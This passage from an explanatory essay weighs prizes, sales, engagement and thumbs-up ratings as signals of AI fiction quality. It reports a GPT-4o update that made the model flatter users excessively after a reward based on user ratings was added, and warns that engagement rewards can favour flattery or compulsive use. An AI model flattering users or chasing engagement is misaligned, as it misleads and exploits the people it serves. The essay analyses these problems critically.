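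The dispute changes little about what the judges measured, since they read the stories without knowing who wrote them. If people wrote the stories unaided, the critics mistook an ornate human style for a machine's. If AI helped with any of them, experienced judges can prefer such prose to thousands of other entries, as Chakrabarty's trained readers preferred the fine-tuned models' passages. Either way, the prize doesn't show who wrote the text, so a developer who uses prize lists to find human writing for a model to imitate may now collect some writing from other models.

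A prize also provides very little data. The Commonwealth judges shortlisted 25 stories and chose five winners. The other 7,781 entries were unpublished when submitted, so a developer can't easily get the texts for comparison. Prizes are therefore better for choosing examples to imitate than for supplying a reward.

### Sales of novels drafted with AI

Sales can be counted even when people disagree about who wrote a book, but an author's total sales depend heavily on how many books they have published. In February 2026, *The New York Times* profiled a romance author who had published about 200 novels drafted with AI. That output doesn't prove that readers like AI fiction, because 200 novels that sell 100 copies each sell as many as one novel that sells 20,000. An author who can draft books very quickly can earn a living from titles that each sell few copies.

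Most people buy a novel before they have read it, so sales partly reflect the appeal of the cover, description, price and genre, and may include readers who gave up after ten pages. For a developer, the share of readers who finish a book and then buy another under the same author's name would be more useful than total sales, because a second purchase is better evidence that the reader liked the first book. Even that share would show only that readers got the kind of book they wanted, and many romance readers want a familiar plot.

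### Time spent and thumbs up

Chat services can observe what readers do after every reply, and some have trained models on that data. An early example is *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), from Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters. The company trained a reward model on labels drawn automatically from users' behaviour. It left the language model unchanged, but had it write several candidate replies and sent the user the one that the reward model scored highest.

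Chai tested this on groups of 10,000 new users a day. Average conversation length grew by up to 70%, and the share of users who came back rose by more than 30%. Users were assigned at random, so the reward probably caused these large increases. But a person may keep talking because the story is good, because the character flatters them, or because they find it hard to stop, and conversation length doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

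Engagement is a particular problem as a signal for fiction, because a good ending lets the reader stop. When the engineer in story A switches off the exchange, the reader has nothing more to ask. Training on conversation length would reward a model for making the phone ring again. Engagement could reasonably guide a serial or a game, where much of the pleasure is wanting the next part, if the developer also asks users later whether they were glad they spent the time.

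Users give their opinion directly when they click a thumbs-up button, but OpenAI has noted that such feedback can favour more agreeable answers. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), published by the company, says the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

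OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. Several changes went into the update at once, so OpenAI's explanation doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

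A writer who asks a model for an opinion on her own draft may well give a thumbs-up to praise and a thumbs-down to useful criticism, such as a note that her last paragraph explains too much. Her ratings are probably more trustworthy when she asks the model to write a story, since she has less at stake. OpenAI still found thumbs-down ratings useful because they usually mean that something went wrong, such as a story that ignored the request. A developer could use them to find failures, and ask blinded readers to decide which of two competent stories is better.
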